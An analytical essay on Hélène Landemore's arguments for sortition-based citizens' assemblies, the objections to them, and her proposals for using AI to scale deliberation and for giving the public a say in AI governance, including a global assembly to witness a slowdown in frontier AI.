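The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy* that lottocratic proposals require citizens to defer blindly to others' decisions, which she considers incompatible with self-government. An assembly may begin as a representative sample of the public, but its members then spend months hearing evidence and changing their minds, while the public does not. By the end, people outside the assembly can no longer assume that its members think as they do, and they cannot correct the members by voting.

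Landemore replies that the two groups don't diverge very far. She says polls showed majority support in France for 13 of the climate convention's 14 main proposals, all except a lower speed limit on motorways. The members could have asked for a referendum on these proposals but mostly chose not to, which she blames on hostile social media posts that misled them about public opinion. Voters in Ireland also followed their assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage. But the political scientist Christopher Achen points out in Mansbridge's symposium that polls already showed majorities for change in Ireland before those votes. He adds that voters in British Columbia twice rejected electoral reform, which their assembly had supported, by large margins once the campaigns had more publicity.

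Chwalisz raises the harder problem that voters in a referendum have not studied the question as the assembly has, so letting them overrule it could waste what its members learned. But if voters can't overrule it, Lafont's objection stands. Landemore chooses the referendum and hopes that the campaign before it will also be deliberative. This solution is imperfect, but it lets people outside the assembly reject its proposals.

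Members chosen by lot also cannot lose their seats at the next election, so other citizens can only watch if members follow their own odd views or do the bare minimum for their pay. Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati criticise lottocracy in their book *The Lottocratic Mentality*, and GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* takes up their concern that sortition downplays citizens' political agency. Supporters of sortition see an advantage in members not facing re-election. In *Democracy Without Politicians*, Troy (2026) presents the view of former Vermont legislator Terry Bouricius that we would never accept jurors who raised campaign money and met privately with the prosecution.

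Landemore points out that we already accept juries, though nobody can vote them out, and she relies on transparency, rotation and citizens' initiatives to keep members honest. But a jury decides one case under a judge's supervision, whereas her mini-public could legislate on anything. Ethan Leib, a law professor, suggests in the symposium that assemblies should borrow more from juries, including oaths and outside legal checks. Landemore welcomes his suggestions. They would probably prevent some abuses, but they would not let citizens punish a merely bad decision.

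### Who accepts, and who steers

Achen's most damaging evidence is about refusals. About 80 percent of the people invited to Iceland's forum declined, and in Canada and the Netherlands well over 90 percent did. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, well-educated people held more than twice their proportionate share of seats. Landemore replies that quotas, payment and childcare reduce such distortions, and that elected parliaments are far less representative. The comparison with parliaments is fair, but it supports her case from equality more than her epistemic case, which depends on the assembly reproducing differences in thinking that no quota measures. Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman go further in *Demographic Tokenism in Lottocracy* and question whether demographic proportionality is much of a virtue in a system where so few citizens hold power.

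Refusals also undermine one of Landemore's calculations. She imagines a population in which 25 percent are white supremacists, and an assembly of 50 people chosen by a new lottery every four years. The chance that white supremacists get a majority in any one draw is 0.0038 percent, and it would take 72,924 years for the chance of this happening at least once to reach 50 percent. But if they accepted invitations three times as often as everyone else, they would make up half of the people willing to serve. Without stratification by political views, their chance of a majority in a single draw would then be about 44 percent. Achen similarly warns that angry citizens may join assemblies in large numbers in hard times.

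Organisers can also shape the result, since they choose the experts and the timetable. Landemore has come to share this worry. She says that when she served on the end-of-life convention's committee, she wondered why its fifteen members should decide which citizens got to speak to Macron. She also quotes a former member of the convention who said the citizens had so little control that they never learned to govern themselves. When offered the choice, they let the facilitators write the report because they didn't trust each other.

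Landemore's attempt at a remedy is a citizens' assembly on property taxes in Connecticut, which Troy described as under way in September 2026. Organisers sent out 240,000 invitation letters. The seventeen members of the assembly's governance committee, including Landemore, were to give up their votes on July 11 so that the citizens could choose their own experts and procedures, within some fixed limits. This would reduce the organisers' influence after that date, but they would still have chosen the subject and the starting rules.

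### From advice to power

Governments can ignore an assembly. Achen counted no laws from about fifty other Irish proposals, or from the assemblies in Iceland and three Canadian provinces. Landemore responds with OECD figures, according to which public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81 percent of 55 cases. However, the OECD had documented more than 600 cases and had data on acceptance for only those 55, and accepting a recommendation is easier than enacting it.

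She concludes that purely advisory assemblies are too weak and that governments can too easily use them for show. In *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), she declares electoral democracy "beyond repair" and argues that citizens should rule in place of elected politicians. Porter admires much of the book but would first like to see a clearly successful assembly with the final say on a pressing national issue. Landemore's nearest example is Michigan, where a commission of thirteen ordinary voters drew the state's electoral maps in 2021. Its decision was binding, but the commission had only one narrow task and was far too small to be representative of the state's population.

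Other reviewers object to the goal itself. Nwanevu (2026), in *Can We Save Democracy?*, argues that Landemore's proposals would disempower ordinary citizens as surely as they would politicians. Rentoul (2026), in *Democracy without division*, credits the Irish assemblies with helping politicians overcome inertia, but wishes she had settled for assemblies and referendums as additional tools. The record so far fits Rentoul's more modest position better, since the French and Irish assemblies all worked alongside elected governments. Porter also doubts that anyone can abolish political leadership. He notes that a forceful surgeon whom Landemore calls Omar won great respect in the climate convention, and suspects that shy and tired members would gradually defer to such people.

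Landemore's account of why assemblies work has changed too. She told Chwalisz that she had approached the subject as a "hyper-rationalist" and was shocked by the affection among the climate convention's members, who hugged, joked and spoke of having become a family. She now thinks a group gains the benefits of collective intelligence only after its members have formed such bonds. Hong and Page's model has no such condition, and it could work against the diversity she values. In her 2018 essay, she warned that people hide their disagreements because voicing them is emotionally difficult. Friendship may make disagreeing easier, or harder because members have more to lose.

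## From citizens' assemblies to the governance of AI

Even a large assembly leaves nearly everyone out. Landemore thinks AI could help by letting far more people deliberate, and she also thinks citizens chosen by lot should help govern AI. Either claim could be true without the other. The public might deserve a say over AI even if AI is a poor moderator, and a good AI moderator would be just as useful in debates on other subjects, such as pensions.

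### AI as an aid to deliberation

Deliberative democrats hold that laws are legitimate only if they result from a public exchange of reasons that includes everyone as equals. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Landemore points out that such an exchange stops working when the group grows past a limit somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people, so deliberative democrats seem to have to choose between good deliberation and mass participation.

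The philosopher Joshua Cohen set out the deliberative ideal in 1989 without limiting how many people could deliberate. Jürgen Habermas thought that only formal institutions such as parliaments and courts should deliberate in a structured way. Everyone else would talk freely in cafés, newspapers and associations, and the media and political parties would pass their ideas on to those institutions. Landemore doubts that this unstructured discussion produces a fair agenda, because powerful people get more of a hearing. She thinks the gap between what the public wants and what it gets eventually leads to outbursts such as the Brexit vote and France's Yellow Vest protests.

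Macron answered the Yellow Vests with the Great National Debate, which ran for two months in 2019. About 500,000 people attended some 10,000 local meetings, the government's website received 1.9 million contributions, and 21 assemblies chosen by lot also met. Landemore estimates that 1.5 percent of the population took part, but she doesn't think the debate counted as mass deliberation. Most participants were self-selected. Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers were overrepresented at the local meetings, and few of the working-class people who had started the protests came. Visitors to the website could post opinions but couldn't discuss them, and the local meetings had no facilitators. The organisers also had no good way to combine the meetings, the posts and the conclusions of the assemblies.

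Landemore was most impressed by the assemblies chosen by lot. Twelve of the 18 called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition, which she takes as a sign that separate random groups reach similar conclusions. Dominique Schnapper had objected that even the same group might reach a different conclusion if a different person spoke first. The agreement is weak evidence against this objection, because it concerns one idea and the assemblies were not fully independent. On the first evening, organisers showed them an hour-long presentation of the debate's provisional results.

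Landemore considers two ways of involving more people. The first is Mass Online Deliberation, a design by the retired engineer Cyril Velikanov in which perhaps hundreds of thousands of people share one online space, and algorithms group their proposals so that nobody has to read everything. She worries that most people would scroll passively and that volunteers would again be unrepresentative. The second is a large number of assemblies chosen by lot, with organisers reshuffling the members after each round. It would be impractical for everybody in France to talk to everybody else this way. In assemblies of 100, each person meets at most 99 others per round, so 67 million people would need about 677,000 rounds, or more than 1,800 years at one round a day.

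Landemore would settle for 10 to 15 percent of the population taking part, or roughly 7 to 10 million people in France. She admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests that organisers could instead stop once they have covered a wide enough range of views. A few thousand people chosen by lot would probably include even quite rare views, so under the second rule organisers could stop long before millions had taken part. The larger number seems to matter much more for legitimacy than for better decisions.

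In either design, AI could take over from people in moderating discussions, translating, checking facts and sorting arguments. Landemore also lists jobs that human staff couldn't do at this scale, such as following thousands of conversations, telling participants when they start repeating themselves, and carrying promising ideas from one assembly to another. She recognizes that an AI might spread hateful ideas this way and proposes an ethics committee to check for them.

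Using the same model to moderate, check and summarise every discussion would also create a problem for her epistemic argument, because the model's biases would push all the discussions in the same direction and the discussions' errors wouldn't cancel out. Landemore reports elsewhere that *The Economist* compared 25 AI models with survey respondents from 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any of those societies.

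Her answer to the question in the paper's title is a qualified yes. AI can help many more people deliberate, but it cannot enable everyone to deliberate with everyone else. She also does not count it as deliberation when an AI only combines written opinions, because people are not exchanging reasons with each other. She mentions that researchers at DeepMind were exploring systems that build a consensus from such opinions.

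DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a system of this kind, though it adds a round of criticism. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes a revised version. In experiments with groups of up to five people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and ended up less divided.

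These are good results, but they support only part of what Landemore hopes for. Participants respond to a statement and never talk to one another. The experiments also measured whether people endorsed a statement, and a group can endorse a bad policy. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and repeating the process among groups of tables. They say this still needs testing. A statement meant to please a thousand people might be bland, and it would be hard to notice if the AI had made up some of the opinions behind it. Participants might also misstate their views to steer the result, especially when real decisions depend on it.

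### The case for a public say over AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus both told the US Congress they wanted a government agency for AI. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) objected that neither had mentioned the public. They proposed a global assembly that would set limits for AI and write a universal bill of rights, with local assemblies to work out specific policies. The United Nations would commission the process, but separate groups would design and run it. Their main premise is that AI will affect billions of people, who therefore deserve to be included.

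Landemore relied on much the same premise in *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023), an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine *F&D*. She compared AI to gene editing and argued that citizens should have a voice alongside experts, for example on how AI redistributes income. She also argued that AI would improve democracy, and that this better democracy would have the legitimacy and knowledge to oversee AI. This could put AI companies in the awkward position of supplying the tools that the public uses to regulate them. In early 2024, Landemore urged the World Economic Forum to back a permanent global citizens' assembly on climate and AI.

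By August 2026, she thought there might not be time to begin with an assembly. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

1. AI systems ask hundreds of millions of people what they want the technology to do and what it should never do, and turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
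3. Citizens' assemblies in every country and region, combined with referendums where possible, lead up to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text.

The first stage comes close to combining opinions, which she refused to call deliberation. Her earlier paper allowed this as a starting point, and she uses it as one here. But if time is as short as she fears, the first stage may be all that happens. She accepts that AI users are not representative of humanity and that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected the exclusion. That is true, but the correction took a very long time, and she wants to start online because there may be only a few years.

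Her main premise is again that people deserve a say in what will disrupt their lives. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), she also discussed why officials, experts and companies shouldn't decide alone what AI is for. Cognitive diversity has a smaller role in the August essay, where she hopes that a wider range of minds will catch what a narrower range misses. Her best evidence for this comes from 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, that model gave less biased answers than the company's standard model. This suggests that public input can improve an AI system, but it doesn't show that the contributors' diversity caused the improvement.

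### Consultations run by AI companies

The plan depends on companies that Landemore has advised and criticised. She sat on the board of academic advisers for OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. She helped write the call for proposals and choose the winners, and she discloses this role in her essays. The August essay also includes a note that she used Anthropic's model Claude to brainstorm how the stages would fit together.

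Meta has run the largest deliberations so far. In 2022, it brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and it later held smaller forums on generative AI. Landemore told Democracy Technologies that Meta was "completely intransparent about the outcomes" and that the exercise sounded more and more like public relations. Although she knew some of the organisers, she could not find out what had happened to the recommendations. She also said that AI companies' incentives conflict with the common good and that public money should pay for platforms for such deliberations.

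This fits badly with the August essay, where she tells Meta's chief executive that his forums proved large-scale deliberation can work and asks him to make them a standing global institution. She explains that only the AI platforms can reach so many people quickly, and she wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own the process. But the companies would still run the first stage, and her complaint about Meta is a good reason for somebody else to publish the results.

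### A witness that rivals can trust

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that this agreement won't stop the race. American companies compete with each other, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage. The companies cite the race with China to argue against regulation at home.

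Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that somebody else will. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country could gain by racing on.

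An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each side, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Slowing down is then better only if the rival is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. A joint slowdown is harder to achieve with more players. If each of five rivals independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 77 percent, which is barely enough. With ten rivals, the chance falls to 60 percent, which is below the threshold, so everyone races.

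According to Landemore and Tang, the players need verification and a witness that all of them believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which could provide the verification. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. In this argument, the members' diversity matters because it makes the assembly harder for rivals to dismiss as one side's instrument, whether or not it makes the members better at solving problems.

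The argument fails if the race is not a stag hunt. Suppose racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone can't help. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead because the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely and a lead would be decisive would disagree, and a witness would not change its mind on either point.

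It is also unclear why Washington and Beijing would trust the assembly as a witness. The assemblies in France and Ireland never had to convince a hostile government of anything. Ordinary citizens can't inspect an AI model themselves, so the assembly would depend on technical evaluators for its facts. If a lottery followed world population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 170 members from China and about 40 from the United States. American officials might suspect that Beijing could put pressure on the Chinese members, but giving the two countries equal numbers would abandon the equal chance of selection that makes a lottery attractive.

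### Which AI questions suit an assembly

Only the appeal to cognitive diversity depends on the Diversity Trumps Ability theorem, and it is a minor part of the argument for these proposals. It could be a larger part, since the uncertainty about AI resembles the political uncertainty in *Democratic Reason*. Landemore's essays on AI don't sort questions by how predictable they are, but she and Sakai found that random groups tend to do better when past success is a poor guide to future success. If this result applied to AI, it would favour citizens on questions such as how AI will change work or family life, where nobody has much of a record of being right. Experts would do better at measuring how much computing power a company is using, or at testing whether a model can break into a computer network.

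Nobody has a long record of predicting how a much more capable model will behave, but the theorem also requires problem solvers who can make some progress and recognise a better answer. Most randomly chosen citizens probably couldn't do either when the problem is finding a technical method of controlling such a model, so a varied group of specialists would fit the theorem better. The theorem also doesn't cover how much risk a society should accept in return for faster medical research, because people disagree about the goal itself. The case for asking citizens about this trade-off rests on their right to a say.

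Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, reaches a similar division without the theorem. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They shouldn't diagnose a technical incident, because that calls for speed and specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly set beforehand. This division would suit Landemore and Tang's proposal quite well. The assembly could decide what counts as too fast, evaluators could check whether a company had kept to the limit, and the assembly could then review everyone's conduct.

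### Getting anyone to listen

An assembly that breaks up after its final report has no organised supporters to defend its work. Parties, unions and churches bring the same people together for years, so members learn to compromise with people they will need again. ISAIAH, a multi-faith coalition in Minnesota, nearly split in 2022 when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The decision angered the coalition's progressive Christians and pleased many of its Muslim and rural members. But after years of working together they stayed united, and in 2023 they helped win a large package of social legislation. The lack of lasting organisation is a stronger objection to replacing elected parliaments than to Landemore's AI proposals, which mostly add to existing institutions, though those proposals still need people to fight for the results.

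Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, makes a related criticism of using AI to expand deliberation. Governments often ignore what citizens recommend, and he warns that unless this changes, larger exercises risk "scaling only frustration". Most Americans already support background checks for all gun buyers, for example, and a bigger discussion wouldn't remove the political obstacles. He thinks large numbers of participants make a result harder to ignore, but only if people also organise. He suggests that AI could help them identify possible allies or the right moment to put pressure on legislators, though he admits that such tools don't yet exist at scale and that opponents could use them too.

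Landemore's August essay gives a partial answer. She compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments invoke. Such a constitution would give a coalition something to organise around, and those who refused to join could lose access to joint safety research or computer chips. The comparison is reasonable, but the declaration took decades to gain its influence. The threat to withhold chips is also weak against the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips.

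Public institutions may not be ready to run such a process either. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but governments lack the staff, purchasing rules and auditing skills to control them. He imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might fold those 200 into a general category or drop them. This would be especially damaging for Landemore, who wants to include so many people because some hold rare perspectives. Weinberg recommends letting participants correct summaries before officials see them, which seems a sensible condition for the first stage of her plan.

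The UN may be no better prepared, though it created a scientific panel and a forum for governments on AI in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). DemocracyNext, which Landemore advises, warns on its website DemNext that global bodies can't enforce their principles and that global consultations tend to produce vague recommendations. It cites the global climate assembly of 2021, whose declaration included seven one-sentence statements, one of them calling on all governments to uphold the Paris Agreement. Landemore cites the same assembly, where a Brazilian seamstress worked with an Afghan shepherd, as proof that people from all over the world can deliberate together. Both points seem right. Her 2023 plan to leave specific policies to local assemblies would help make recommendations less vague, and Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included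 a similar option that combined a global assembly chosen by lot with self-organised community ones. But local assemblies can't set a limit on the pace of AI development, because it has to be both specific and global.
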